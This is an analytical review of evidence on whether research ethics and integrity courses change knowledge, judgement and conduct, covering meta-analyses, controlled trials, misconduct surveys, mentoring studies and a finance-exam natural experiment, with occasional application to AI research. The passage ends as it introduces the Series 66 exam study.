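Johannes Katsarov's group restricted its meta-analysis to courses that dealt with research ethics or integrity. That left 30 studies, published between 1990 and 2020, with 75 effect sizes. The group also analysed each kind of learning separately and found average effect sizes of 0.64 for knowledge, 0.41 for judgement, 0.46 for attitudes, 0.42 for sensitivity (noticing an ethical problem) and 0.69 for behaviour.

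The behaviour figure is the highest of the five and the least reliable. It is based on five results from 121 people, and the category includes what people planned to do and how confident they felt, as well as what they did. One study counted careless answers to a questionnaire as a measure of behaviour. Little of this measures what people did in their research. Better evidence that a class can change conduct comes from animal ethics. *Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication* cites two randomised trials by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues, in which classes on the subject led students to eat less meat at a local restaurant.

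The figure for judgement may also be too high. Katsarov and colleagues estimate that about three unfavourable results went unpublished, and allowing for them lowers the average to 0.33. None of the studies that used Rest's Defining Issues Test found a significant improvement on it. That test asks people to weigh reasons for and against acting in moral dilemmas, and gives higher scores for principled reasons than for self-interested or conventional ones. The gains come from tests written for research ethics.

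Katsarov's group sorted courses into three types. Theoretical courses did not have students work on practical problems. Deliberative courses had them discuss concrete cases, but only as an intellectual exercise. Practical courses had them work out how to deal with a concrete problem and also addressed its emotional and psychological side, for example through role play, personal coaching or an interactive novel. The table shows the average effects, with the number of results in brackets. The last column combines attitudes, sensitivity and behaviour, and a dash means fewer than three results.

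| Type of course | Knowledge | Judgement | Attitudes, sensitivity, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 0.53 (8) | – | 0.30 (8) |
| Deliberative | 0.48 (12) | 0.13 (12) | 0.49 (11) |
| Practical | 1.01 (8) | 0.63 (11) | 0.69 (5) |
| No ethical guidelines | – | 1.08 (3) | 0.47 (9) |
| Guidelines covered superficially | 0.43 (10) | – | 0.42 (9) |
| Students applied the guidelines | 0.81 (15) | 0.37 (16) | 0.64 (5) |

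Deliberative courses barely improved judgement, although half of the 99 research integrity teachers in a European survey regarded case discussion as the best way to teach ethics. The gap between practical and deliberative courses grew when Katsarov's group allowed for other differences between the courses. This gap is the group's most credible finding, because they registered the prediction before they coded the studies and the result held when they left out individual studies.

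The category "judgement-based training" therefore includes courses that differ greatly. The Oxford class on data science seems to fall between the two types. Students imagined themselves as the researchers, which is the personal element that Katsarov's group looked for, but Yuan and colleagues do not mention emotions or pressure. If the class was mainly an intellectual exercise, the pooled evidence suggests that it would have done little to improve the students' judgement, however lively the discussion.

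Some of the other results from Katsarov's group should carry less weight. They chose their final statistical models from hundreds of candidates, and the one for knowledge explained all the variation between 28 results, which is suspiciously good for so few data. Their finding that courses using more teaching methods did worse contradicts the Oklahoma group's 2009 meta-analysis, which recommended using several activities. The two groups also disagree about teaching mixed disciplines together. Earlier reviews warned against it, but Katsarov's group found no harm.

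Rule-based training teaches the rules fairly well. Students gained the most knowledge when they worked individually, as an online module allows, and when they applied ethical guidelines. Making a course compulsory reduced the gain in knowledge by 0.31 but had no clear effect on judgement.

Ethics training in business schools and companies has had similar results. Waples, Antes and colleagues (2009) pooled 25 programmes in *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* and found minimal effects. A later meta-analysis, which included training inside organisations, found that focused workshops for professionals worked especially well, much as separate seminars did in the sciences.

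### Whether to teach the rules at all

Overall, the courses that did best in Katsarov's analysis tended not to teach ethical standards. This surprised the group, which had expected rules to help with knowledge, attitudes and sensitivity, and had doubted only that they would help with judgement.

The finding holds for some outcomes but not others. Leaving guidelines out was plainly bad for knowledge, but in the analysis that pooled every outcome, courses without guidelines scored 0.35 higher than courses that covered them superficially. For judgement, the simple averages differ widely, at 1.08 without guidelines and 0.37 where students applied them. But the 1.08 comes from only three results, and guidelines made no significant difference once the group allowed for other features. The averages for attitudes, sensitivity and behaviour favour courses in which students applied the guidelines.

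The evidence that rules damage judgement is thin, though the proposed reasons are plausible. People may resist a conclusion handed to them before they have reached it themselves, and a student who already has the official answer has less reason to work on the problem. Clear rules may also let people defer to them instead of thinking, which resembles the worry that committee approval dulls a researcher's sense of responsibility. If this is right, a university cannot improve a compliance course just by adding a debate at the end, because students' judgement will already have suffered.

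Mumford and several colleagues disagreed in *Nature Immunology* in 2016, arguing that science ethics courses should integrate the two approaches, which they called compliance and analysis. Their own course already does this, since students read the guidelines before the first class. In the 2009 meta-analysis, the four programmes that taught no specific content left students slightly worse off, which also supports their argument.

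An experiment gives more direct evidence on this question than comparisons between courses can. Lauren Harkrider and colleagues at Oklahoma added a 90-minute block to the second day of the sensemaking course in 2012 and varied how students worked with cases. According to Mumford, students did better when the material linked the cases to codes of conduct and had them use the codes to forecast what would happen. They remembered more, made more ethical decisions about a new case, and scored higher on the decision-making test at the end of the course. All the students were already taking two days of judgement-based training, so the experiment shows that codes can strengthen such a course, but not that teaching codes alone would improve judgement.

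The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Katsarov's group also suggests that teachers could introduce guidelines by having students apply them to complex cases that still need individual judgement. Harkrider's students did something close to this. In Cedar's case, students would draft a consent form for him before the teacher introduced the regulation on consent. They would then check the form against the regulation and argue about what the regulation leaves open.

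In other experiments in the same extra block, students learned more and made better decisions when a case described how the people affected felt, which supports the emphasis on emotion. Adding alternative endings to a case made the results worse, perhaps because it overloaded the students. Katsarov's group would like more studies that randomly assign students to versions of the same course that differ in only one way.

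A course's focus may matter as much as its style. Another analysis sorted 330 ethics programmes into eight types. Training in how professionals make decisions had an average effect of 0.50, and training in the rules of a particular field had one of 0.46. The average was 0.37 for teaching people to adhere to norms and 0.31 for general discussion. A researcher might learn more from a good course on the rules of data protection than from an unfocused conversation about the ethics of AI.

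### Ordinary courses can do harm

Someone had thought most of the courses in these meta-analyses worth evaluating, and many in the 2009 set had outside funding. Antes, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the effects that existing instruction on responsible conduct of research*, studied courses that universities were already running. They approached more than 200 instructors at 21 American research universities and medical schools. Forty enrolled their courses, and 173 participants took the Oklahoma test.

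On average, the courses had no effect on how ethical the participants' decisions were (−0.08). Decisions about the business side of research, such as bidding for contracts, got worse. Participants got better at recognising their situation and examining their own motives. But they became less likely to seek help or consider other people's perspectives, and more likely to choose responses involving deception, retaliation or avoiding responsibility.

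Some of these shifts were large. Mumford and Antes give figures, apparently from the same project, for 53 people who took required, semester-long courses. Preference for deceptive responses rose by 1.53 and for retaliation by 1.16, while help-seeking fell by 1.79. Questioning one's own judgement rose by 0.99, so the courses seem to have taught some good habits as well as bad ones.

Antes and colleagues suggest three explanations. The courses may have overemphasized staying out of trouble, which would teach students to protect themselves. They may have made students overconfident that they could handle ethical problems alone, which fits the fall in help-seeking. Or they may have encouraged students to see themselves as ethical people and to worry less because they had taken the course.

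The study cannot establish that the courses caused the harm, because the same people took the test before and after, and a semester in a competitive laboratory could also have made them more guarded. Only a fifth of the instructors agreed to take part, and each course supplied about four participants on average. If the willing instructors were the more conscientious ones, the typical course may be worse than these results suggest. The test also came from a group whose own course teaches the strategies it scores.

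The difference between teaching judgement and teaching rules does not explain the poor results either. The instructors of the required courses were mostly senior academics who had taught ethics before, and they reported using cases and group activities as well as covering the NIH guidelines. A university can therefore meet the NIH's requirements, including face-to-face discussion, with a course that does not improve its students' decisions.

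## Whether the gains last and whether the tests measure conduct

Evaluators mostly measured the gains from good courses with tests given at the end of each course. Those gains might not improve conduct, because people may forget what they learned or the tests may not measure anything that affects how they behave at work.

Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews evidence on health care, published a stricter review than the Oklahoma group's. In *Interventions to prevent misconduct and promote integrity in research and publication*, Marusic, Wager and colleagues (2016) screened more than 20,000 publications but accepted only studies with a control group. Of the 31 studies that qualified, 15 were randomised trials. The 31 studies had 9,571 participants in total, most of them students.

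This rule excluded much of the evidence for judgement-based training. Marusic and colleagues left out the Oklahoma group's 2008 tests of the sensemaking course and Harkrider's experiment with codes of conduct because they judged that neither had an adequate control group. They kept one of the 20 studies they counted in the Oklahoma group's 2009 meta-analysis.

They concluded that it is uncertain whether training reduces misconduct. None of the studies had tested whether a course reduces fabrication or falsification. Sixteen studies did measure what people did, but 14 of these dealt with plagiarism and the other two with a journal's authorship form. None showed whether a general course on research integrity changes how people do research.

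General courses changed some attitudes but had minimal or short-lived effects on knowledge. In *Do interventions to reduce misconduct actually work?*, a Retraction Watch interview about the review, Elizabeth Wager and Ana Marusic suggested this was because most researchers probably already know what misconduct is, so they don't commit it out of ignorance.

In the two authorship trials, which Marusic co-wrote, a medical journal varied the form on which authors described their contributions to a paper, and offered no teaching. More authors met the standard criteria for authorship when the form stated how many contributions they needed. Wager and Marusic think that several cheap changes like this might together reduce misconduct more than compulsory courses do. But stating the requirement may also help undeserving authors claim to meet it.

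### Why plagiarism training did better

Training reduced plagiarism in nine of the 14 studies, made no difference in four and had mixed results in one. Practical exercises and text-matching software, which compares a student's work with existing documents, seemed to help most. Marusic and colleagues still rate this evidence as low quality.

Wager and Marusic gave Retraction Watch two reasons why plagiarism might be an exception. Students often misunderstand its technical definition. Some believe they can copy long passages from a source if they cite it, and a teacher can correct that in a few minutes. Software also makes plagiarism easy to count, so a study can detect a small change. No similar tool exists for counting undeserved authorship. A scientist who invents data already knows that it is wrong, so a course has no misunderstanding to correct.

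The plagiarism studies also measured both what students knew and what they did, and one sometimes improved without the other. In one randomised trial, students heard a 30-minute presentation on plagiarism, and some of them also did homework on recognising it. The homework group made fewer citation errors in their term papers but scored no higher on a knowledge test. In another study, students on a research methods course built around plagiarism got better at spotting it in test examples but paraphrased no better in their own assignments.

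Some of the improvement may come from fear of getting caught. At a Croatian medical school, students plagiarised less when teachers warned them that they would check essays and penalise copying than when teachers only explained plagiarism and how to avoid it. But an American randomised trial found that warning students about text-matching software made no difference.

Some lapses in AI research resemble accidental plagiarism. A researcher who leaves login credentials in shared code has usually made a technical mistake, which a program can detect and an hour of practice might prevent. Deciding whether to release a model that others could misuse is different, because the researcher may know all the relevant rules and still misjudge the risk. The success of plagiarism training is therefore weak evidence that a course would improve release decisions.

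### Three months after a lecture course

Since 2014, KU Leuven, a Belgian university, has required new doctoral students to attend three hours of lectures on research integrity. Five lecturers cover general research ethics, data management, plagiarism, conflicts of interest and publication, speaking to 200 to 400 students from every discipline. In the 2018–19 academic year, a team that included two of the lecturers tested whether the session worked.

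The team gave 1,039 doctoral students a questionnaire just before the lectures. Of these, 920 answered it again straight afterwards, and 560 answered a similar one online three months later. The course was compulsory for doctoral students, so the team used 419 master's students as the control group. They answered the questionnaires before and after about four hours of unrelated lectures and again three months later.

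The doctoral students' average knowledge score rose from 3.83 to 4.27 out of 6. The master's students' average also rose, from 3.59 to 3.75, presumably because they had seen the questions before. Subtracting that rise leaves a gain of about a quarter of one question from the lectures. Attitude scores, on a scale from 10 to 50, improved from 39.68 to 42.99 among the doctoral students and from 36.87 to 37.82 among the master's students.

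Three months later, both groups still scored higher than at the start, but the doctoral students' improvement in knowledge and attitudes was no longer significantly larger than the master's students'. Marusic and colleagues report a similar result from a trial of research ethics courses, in which a gain in knowledge had disappeared after three months.

The results for behaviour were mixed. One set of questions covered how often students did things such as asking their supervisor for guidance on research integrity. On these, the doctoral students improved slightly, from 10.94 to 11.30 on a scale from 5 to 15, while the master's students fell from 9.39 to 8.20. The difference between the groups was significant, but about three-quarters of it came from the master's students' decline. Another set had yes-or-no questions, such as whether the student had made a data management plan. Both groups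 improved on these by similar amounts.

The control group was made up of master's students, which makes these results hard to interpret. They do less research, so questions about supervisors and data plans may hardly apply to them, while new doctoral students often write a data plan in their first year with or without a course. Only 30% of the master's students completed all three questionnaires. If these were the keenest, they may have looked better than the whole group would have, which could have hidden a lasting benefit of the course. The team raises this possibility but also points out that lectures are a poor way to teach anything people need to remember.

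The team puts more weight on what the students said about using the lectures. After three months, 93% of the doctoral students who replied had talked to someone about research integrity, and 79% said they had applied something from the course, most often about authorship or data management. The course may have caused this, but the team asked only people who had taken it, so it is unclear how many would have had such conversations anyway. Only 13% had talked to a supervisor, who is often the person best placed to change how a student works.

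### Six months after a course in decision-making

A three-hour lecture is a weak form of training. *Effects of a Novel Responsible Conduct of Research Training Program* (2026) followed doctoral students in biology and biomedicine who took a course on making professional decisions. The course teaches the SMART strategies: seek help, manage your emotions, anticipate consequences, recognise rules and context, and test your assumptions and motives. These closely resemble the Oklahoma group's seven strategies and come from a programme for researchers who had already had trouble with regulations or research integrity in their laboratories. According to the National Academies, a course on the SMART strategies described by Tristan McIntosh spends most of its time on role play, reflection, quizzes and case studies.

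One cohort of 109 students took an existing version of the course. The next two cohorts, 195 students in all, took a version revised to suit students from different cultures and scored higher on professional decision-making. Because the cohorts took the course at different times and students were not randomly assigned to them, the revision may not be the only reason for the difference.

The researchers then tried to help students apply the lessons in the laboratory. They randomly assigned students from the two later cohorts to a control group or to a monthly follow-up for five months. Each month, those in the follow-up group described a recent professional challenge, what they had done about it, and how they meant to use the strategies in future. The follow-up did not increase students' reported use of the strategies. Random assignment makes this the best-designed test described here of whether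 a classroom skill can be turned into a habit.

Most of the 11 students interviewed thought the follow-up had made them more reflective and deliberate. So the students liked the exercise, but their reports of what they did showed no benefit. Wager and Marusic warned that asking students whether they enjoyed a course shows almost nothing about its effects.

One encouraging result was that students who had scored low before the course still showed gains in decision-making six months after it. If this holds up, training may be most helpful to the people who need it most, including some of those in the middle whom Lasagna left out.

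However, low scorers tend to do better the next time they take a test even if they have learned nothing, because part of a low score is bad luck. Results from a similar test give an idea of the size of this effect. In *Professional Decision-Making in Research (PDR)*, DuBois, Chibnall and colleagues (2016) found a correlation of 0.70 between two versions of their test, so a person who scores one standard deviation below average on one version should score only 0.7 below on the other. That is a gain of 0.3 standard deviations without any teaching, larger than what is conventionally called a small effect. A fair evaluation of the course would compare low scorers who took it with low scorers who did not.

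### What a test score means

Whether a course seems to work also depends on the test. *How is the Impact of Responsible Conduct of Research Education Evaluated?* (van Loon, Crean and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 162 articles on evaluating such courses. Only 46 used or presented a measure that they described as validated. Van Loon and colleagues looked for measures that dealt with research and had published evidence behind them, asked experts for more, and ended up with 15, of which three had strong evidence.

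One of the 15 includes a question about peer review. A journal editor sends you a manuscript that you think is very good, and it contains a new insight relevant to a paper you are writing. You must pick the most appropriate of four actions.

A test made of such questions should be reliable, meaning that a person who has not changed gets about the same score each time. Most of the developers checked only whether people's answers to the questions in a test were consistent with one another. None gave the same people the same test twice to see whether their scores were stable. This is a serious gap because most evaluations compare scores before and after a course, and scores can rise without any course, as they did among the Leuven master's students.

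The test should also be valid, meaning that it measures what its developers say it measures. Developers usually start by asking experts whether the questions cover the subject and have the right answers, which catches some mistakes but not all. Six experts checked the Leuven questionnaire, and the team dropped seven questions as a result. One of the remaining questions asked who owns the data a doctoral student collects, and the team later realised that the university had no explicit policy on this. Removing the question did not alter the results.

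Developers can also check whether scores relate to other traits as expected. In the peer-review case, people who choose well should be less cynical about rules and less inclined to excuse themselves. For the PDR, one of the three tests with strong evidence, DuBois and colleagues found that researchers with higher scores were less narcissistic and less cynical, and that scores were unrelated to a tendency to give self-flattering answers. But native English speakers also scored higher, although the test was written for a reading age of about 14, so part of the score may reflect language or culture. AI research groups often include people from many countries, and van Loon and colleagues found no test that had been validated in more than one culture.

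The most important check for conduct is whether people who choose the right answer also do the right thing. For the peer-review question, this would mean finding out how the same researchers behave when they review a rival's manuscript containing an idea they need. The test involves no real competition or temptation, so a researcher could pick the best answer in the classroom and quietly use a rival's idea a month later. None of the 15 tests had evidence on whether answers matched behaviour.

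Van Loon and colleagues excluded the Oklahoma group's test because, in their view, its content did not concern the conduct of research. This is surprising, since its questions include the one about Dr Cedar's consent form. DuBois and colleagues, who include Mumford, call the same test well validated. If van Loon's group was too strict, the evidence is a little better than their count suggests. Still, Marusic and colleagues also found that few studies used validated measures.

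A test that a teacher writes for one course may fit that course better than a standard test, and it can help the teacher improve the course. But it does not allow a fair comparison with other courses, which the meta-analyses of course evaluations were meant to provide.

The tests are also poorly suited to AI research. All 15 include questions on research integrity, but only ten include questions on research ethics, mostly about consent and ethics committees. Only three cover the effects of research on society, and none covers the ethics of new technologies. The closest any of them comes to covering misuse is a question in one test, where people judge what a scientist should do after discovering that the findings could cause serious harm.

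### Which steps of moral behaviour the tests reach

The types of question in the 15 tests correspond roughly to Rest's four steps. The table gives van Loon and colleagues' counts of the tests that include each type, and some tests include more than one. Four tests have questions on knowledge of rules and procedures, which reasoning depends on but which is not one of the steps.

| Rest's step | Closest type of question | Tests that include it |
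|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Can you spot the ethical problem? | 6 |
| Reasoning | Which course of action is best? | 6 |
| Motivation | What do you approve of or value? | 8 |
| Action | What do you, or the people around you, do? | 2 |

Training can improve awareness fairly easily. In one controlled study in the Cochrane review, adding ethics discussions to a life sciences course made undergraduates better at noticing ethical problems but did not improve their reasoning on the Defining Issues Test. The sensemaking course and the revised 2026 course improved reasoning, as measured by tests written for research.

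Motivation is harder to assess because attitude questions measure it badly. It is easy to agree that fabricating data is wrong, but Rest's third step requires someone to put honesty ahead of a career. It is also not always clear which changes in attitude count as progress. In one study, students who role-played ethical problems came to see ethically problematic studies as more useful, with smaller drawbacks, than students who had an ordinary ethics lesson did. They may have learned to appreciate both sides, or to make excuses. At Leuven, students named pressure to publish, competition and the reward for positive results as the main reasons why scientists misbehave, and a course cannot remove any of these.

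The tests measure action by what people report doing or seeing others do. Stated intentions are not a safe substitute for evidence of action. In one randomised trial, some graduate students learned about an authorship policy before considering a case in which a professor took first authorship of a paper from a student's dissertation. Knowing the policy made men more likely to say they would report the professor and women less likely. The plagiarism studies come closest to measuring action, because most of them examined the work that students handed in.

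Measuring the effect on serious misconduct would take a much bigger study than any of these. In pooled surveys that Marusic and colleagues cite, about 2% of scientists admitted fabricating, falsifying or manipulating results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group, four times as many as Leuven managed to follow for three months. Marusic and colleagues suggest following American researchers who take the training that federal funders require. Such a study would also need a reliable count of misconduct, but in most countries institutions and funders rarely publish how many cases they investigate.

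## Surveys and disciplinary records: how trained people behave

Surveys and disciplinary records are more direct evidence of conduct than course tests are. In surveys, scientists report what they have done and whether they had ethics training. Disciplinary records exist in fewer professions, but they don't depend on people admitting misconduct.

### What American scientists admitted

In 2002 Melissa Anderson of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues surveyed two groups of NIH-funded biomedical and social scientists. The early-career group had received postdoctoral support in 2000 or 2001, and the mid-career group had won their first major research grant between 1999 and 2001. Replies came from 1,479 early-career scientists (43%) and 1,768 mid-career scientists (52%).

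The questionnaire covered the scientists' formal ethics training (in a separate course, ordinary coursework, or both), the kinds of guidance they had received from mentors, and whether they had engaged in various questionable behaviours in the previous three years. The team sorted these behaviours into eight categories. In the "cutting corners" category, which included ordinary lapses such as poor monitoring of projects because of overwork, 56% admitted to at least one behaviour, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *The importance of mentoring* (2008).

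In *What do mentoring and training ... have to do with scientists' misbehavior?*, Anderson and colleagues (2007) analysed the answers with logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes answer change with one factor, such as training, while holding others constant. The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so if 20% of people admit something, the odds are 1 to 4. The team held constant gender, field, type of doctorate and whether the degree came from abroad.

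Early-career scientists who had received ethics training were more likely to admit problems with data than those who had not. Among mid-career scientists, those who had both taken a separate ethics course and studied ethics in other courses were less likely to admit problems in the categories of policy, use of funds and cutting corners. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the results cast doubt on the effectiveness of training.

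Neither result is secure. With three forms of training, eight categories and two groups, the team could have made up to 48 comparisons, and at the conventional 5% threshold that many would produce two or three apparent links by chance alone. The finding about data also changed between versions. In an abstract for a 2006 US Office of Research Integrity conference (printed in the programme, ORI 2006), the same team linked training to *less* inappropriate use of data. In both versions, formal training had little overall relationship with conduct, which is the safer conclusion.

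### Did training make people worse, or more honest?

A survey like this cannot show what training caused, because the trained and untrained scientists differed in other ways. Heitman, Anestidou and colleagues point out in *Do Researchers Learn to Overlook Misbehavior?* that 58% of the early-career scientists were postdoctoral fellows on grants that required training. If their laboratories were also more competitive, the pressure to publish could have caused the data problems that seemed to result from training.

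The good result for mid-career scientists has a similar weakness. Most of them finished their degrees before the NIH mandate, so a department that taught ethics both separately and within its coursework probably cared about it more than most. Its graduates may have learned as much from their professors' example as from the classes, and the statistical controls do not account for this. Some respondents may also have committed the lapse before taking the course.

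A more generous reading of the early-career result is that training made people better at recognising their faults and more willing to admit them. Suppose 20% of both trained and untrained scientists mishandled data, and that 80% of the trained scientists who did so admitted it, compared with 60% of the untrained. Then 16% of the trained group and 12% of the untrained group would admit to mishandling data. The odds of admitting it would be about 40% higher in the trained group, although the two groups had behaved identically. If the course had also cut the true rate from 20% to 15%, 12% of each group would have admitted it, and the survey would not have shown the improvement.

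Heitman's group tested new graduate students at three American universities before they had any ethics teaching. In the preliminary results, students with research experience knew research standards less well than those without it, particularly the standards for data management. People who have picked up bad habits in a laboratory may therefore not see them as lapses until someone teaches them otherwise.

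The wording of the questions weakens this reading. One item was about dropping data points "based on a gut feeling that they were inaccurate", and a scientist does not need a course to know whether they did that. But the answer to an item on inadequate record keeping depends on what the person considers adequate. Training might also make people more ashamed of a lapse, and so less willing to admit it. If training made people more candid, trained scientists should have admitted more in most categories, not just one, and the mid-career scientists with the most training should not have admitted less.

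The generous reading is therefore possible, but little evidence supports it. One could test it by comparing what trained and untrained researchers say about their record keeping with an audit of their notebooks. If training only makes researchers more honest, the trained group's answers will match the audit more closely, but their notebooks will be no better than the untrained group's.

### Newer and larger surveys

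Survey methods have improved since 2002, although the newer surveys provide less information about courses. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports answers from 6,813 academics in the Netherlands. To get honest answers about fabrication and falsification, the team used randomised response. In one common version, each person rolls dice in private, and some rolls require a yes and others a no, whatever the truth. A yes therefore doesn't prove that the person did anything wrong, but the researchers know how often the dice force each answer, so they can estimate how many were real admissions.

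By this method, about 8% had fabricated or falsified something in the previous three years, compared with about 2% in the older surveys that Marusic and colleagues cite. About half the respondents said they frequently engaged in at least one questionable research practice, meaning conduct short of fraud that weakens research, such as not reporting a study's flaws. These figures are uncertain because only about 21% of those invited took part at the universities where the team could calculate a response rate.

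The Dutch team measured how strongly researchers subscribe to scientific norms, which ethics courses try to change, but did not compare people who had taken courses with people who had not. Each standard deviation of stronger agreement with the norms went with 12% lower odds of frequent questionable practice and 21% lower odds of fabrication or falsification. Publication pressure went with 22% higher odds of frequent questionable practice. Researchers who thought reviewers would probably detect misconduct had more than a third lower odds of fabricating or falsifying. The result for norms may offer some support for teaching ethics, though people who have broken a norm may also talk themselves out of believing in it.

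*Academic integrity across educational levels* (Johansen and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent source that looks directly at training. It surveyed 3,297 upper secondary, bachelor's and doctoral students in Denmark, Ireland, Portugal and Switzerland. The students judged practices that clearly broke the rules and grey-zone practices, where the right answer depends on context. Doctoral students were better than younger ones at spotting clear violations of citation rules. Students at all levels were poor at identifying grey-zone practices, and the more advanced students did no better. For some of these practices, about 20% of the secondary students recognised the practice, compared with only 14% of the doctoral students, according to i3S, a Portuguese research institute that took part.

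Doctoral and upper secondary students who had received integrity training were better at recognising some of the clear violations, but training had no consistent link with recognising grey zones in any group. An earlier survey of undergraduates, reported in *Grey zones and good practice* (Goddiksen and colleagues, 2023), also found that many could not identify grey-zone problems, with similar results among those who had attended training.

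This counts against the idea that trained people confess more because they recognise more, at least for ambiguous conduct. It also matters for deciding whether to teach rules or judgement. The training European students have received seems to help them with matters that have a rule, but not with matters that need judgement. Much of this training concentrated on plagiarism, so the result may show only that nobody had taught the students about grey zones. Johansen and colleagues draw that conclusion and call for training that covers a wider range of questionable behaviour.

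The students' admissions suggest that they need ethics training. Johansen and colleagues found that 14% of the doctoral students had deleted deviating data based on a gut feeling and 20% had kept inaccurate records. The University of Copenhagen (2026) reports that 45% of the bachelor's students had listed someone on a group assignment who had not contributed.

There is also evidence, much of it from Denmark, that people's views of what is acceptable affect what they admit to. For *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries. Nine out of ten admitted at least one questionable practice in recent publications, but they more readily admitted practices they thought socially acceptable, such as citing their own work too much. So if a course persuades people that a practice is worse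 than they thought, fewer may admit to it even if their behaviour hasn't changed.

### Mentoring as a rival to courses

In Anderson's survey, misbehaviour was more clearly linked to mentoring than to courses. Early-career scientists had lower odds of misbehaving if their mentors had advised them on ethics, research or personal matters, and higher odds if their mentors had advised them on finance and professional survival. Lab Online's *Lecturing on ethics leads to misconduct* (2007) reports that survival advice, which is meant to help people compete, was associated with more misuse of funds, improper peer review, fabrication, falsification and plagiarism.

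Later Dutch data show links in the same direction, but they are small. Gopalakrishna and colleagues scored each person's questionable practices on a scale from 1 to 7. Scores were 0.04 higher for each additional standard deviation of survival mentoring and 0.02 lower for each additional standard deviation of responsible mentoring. The corresponding difference for publication pressure was 0.10. Neither kind of mentoring was clearly linked to frequent questionable practice or to misconduct. A companion paper, *Prevalence of responsible research practices among academics in The Netherlands* (Gopalakrishna, Wicherts and colleagues, 2022), found that academics with more mentoring also reported more responsible practices, such as sharing data and correcting errors.

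Some people have concluded that universities should focus on mentoring. ORI's *Has RCR Training Worked* summarises a 2012 assessment by Donald Kornfeld, who found no survey evidence that training had changed behaviour and recommended policies to improve mentoring. One attraction of this idea is that a supervisor, unlike a lecturer, is present when a student has to decide whether to drop an awkward data point.

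But the evidence for mentoring has the same faults as the evidence against courses. Students who already care about ethics may choose supervisors who talk about it, and may remember those conversations better. Supervisors may give advice on survival because their field is harsh, and that harshness may push people into misconduct. Heitman's results also show the danger of leaving ethics to apprenticeship, since the students who had already worked in laboratories knew the standards less well.

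The philosopher Kenneth Pimple blamed the way universities teach ethics. In *Unintended Consequences of RCR EIT Mandates* (2008), he argues that federal rules encouraged courses, often just a set of web pages, that researchers experience as a nuisance outside their real work, so they learn that ethics doesn't matter much. He wants active researchers to teach ethics throughout research education. Anderson's findings offer this proposal slight support, because mid-career scientists did better when they had ethics in their coursework as well as in a separate course.

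### A course that made misconduct seem normal

A course can also teach something that its teachers did not intend. In 2017 and 2018 the Danish education researcher Laura Louise Sarauw observed a compulsory integrity course for doctoral students at a medical faculty and interviewed some of the participants. The course began with an eight-hour online session on the rules, followed by two days in class that relied heavily on discussion, cases and polls, much as advocates of judgement-based training would want. Sarauw (2021) reports in *The Reversed Causalities of Doctoral Training on Research Integrity* that the teachers wanted students to notice the everyday lapses of honest people. They had little interest in famous frauds, which they thought no course could prevent.

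One teacher showed a drawing of an iceberg, with scandals at the tip and everyday lapses below the water. He then ran an anonymous poll in which 73% of the students said they had lied or cheated since January, though 96% considered themselves honest. Between the two class days, the students wrote up an integrity dilemma from their own research environment.

Sarauw followed three of the students for a year. One, a 35-year-old in neuro-medicine, left feeling that "it's okay to add an extra author" because everyone seemed to do it. He wanted the teachers to say plainly that it was wrong. A 24-year-old in biomedicine had no dilemma to report, so she made one up from five minor stories she got from colleagues. The course's picture of medicine provoked her, and she decided to be one of the good researchers. But she could see how others might decide they had to cheat to compete.

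The third student, aged 27, wanted a research career and depended more on his supervisors. He thought undeserved co-authorship might be worth accepting to gain a foothold in the group. He justified this with a distinction from the course, saying it was questionable practice but not misconduct. None of the three felt able to go back to their group and challenge anyone senior.

A teacher who says that a lapse is widespread hopes to make students watchful, but also tells them what their competitors are doing. A separate survey of upper secondary pupils, led by Johansen, found that questionable conduct was most strongly associated with how pupils thought their peers behaved, while the effect of training was "modest and ambiguous". If people follow their peers, a lecture on how common a practice is may encourage it.

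Three interviews cannot show how often this happens, and Sarauw did not observe what any of the students did in the laboratory. She looked for tensions and problems in the interviews, so she gave less attention to what went well. The course leader did not recognise the conclusion and told her that the course had changed since. The students' knowledge of their own research groups also affected what they took from the course. The student most willing to compromise had encountered the practice before the course.

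The case suggests that judgement needs the support of rules. The student who disliked the open-ended discussion valued the guidelines because they let him object by citing the university's rules instead of his own. Discussion may help a student see why a case is hard, but a junior researcher who has to refuse a professor needs a rule to cite.

### Offenders who had taken the course

Another approach starts with known misconduct and looks back at the offender's training. For *Survey study of research integrity officers' perceptions of research practices* (2020), Michael Kalichman invited the research integrity officers of 62 leading North American universities to describe their most recent finding of misconduct, and 24 did so. Of the 14 who could say whether the offender had taken an in-person course in responsible conduct, nine said yes. Of the 12 who could say the same about online courses,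 six said yes.

These figures show that a course does not prevent all misconduct. Telling whether it prevents any would require knowing how many of the offenders' honest colleagues had also taken one. If 80% of researchers had taken a course and it halved their risk of misconduct, about two-thirds of offenders would still have taken it, which is close to the 64% that Kalichman found. With only 14 cases, the true share of offenders who had taken a course could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 87%.

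Nine of the officers could not say whether the offender had taken an in-person course, so investigators apparently did not consider training very important in explaining the misconduct. Kalichman warns against relying too much on courses and considers the research environment more important. Only four of 21 officers agreed that people in the offender's group had been open with each other about their work, and only four of 17 agreed that group members had felt able to speak up. Eight of 20 thought the offender had received adequate mentoring. But the officers already knew that misconduct had happened in these groups, which probably made every fault easier to see.

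### An exam, and the records of the people who passed it

The strongest evidence that ethics teaching affects conduct comes from finance. Americans who want to sell investment advice must pass qualifying exams, such as the Series 66. This exam has a technical part on investments and markets, and a part on rules and ethics. The rules section covers topics such as record keeping and when an adviser may take possession of a client's money. The ethics section focuses on the duty to put the client's interests first.

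Until 2010, 80% of the exam's questions were on rules and ethics. The exam's designers then cut this share to 50% to make room for more technical material, so advisers who qualified before and after the change had to prepare differently. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) used this change to study the effect on conduct, with data on nearly 1.2 million financial representatives and advisers between 2007 and 2017 (Sutherland, 2020, *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least*).

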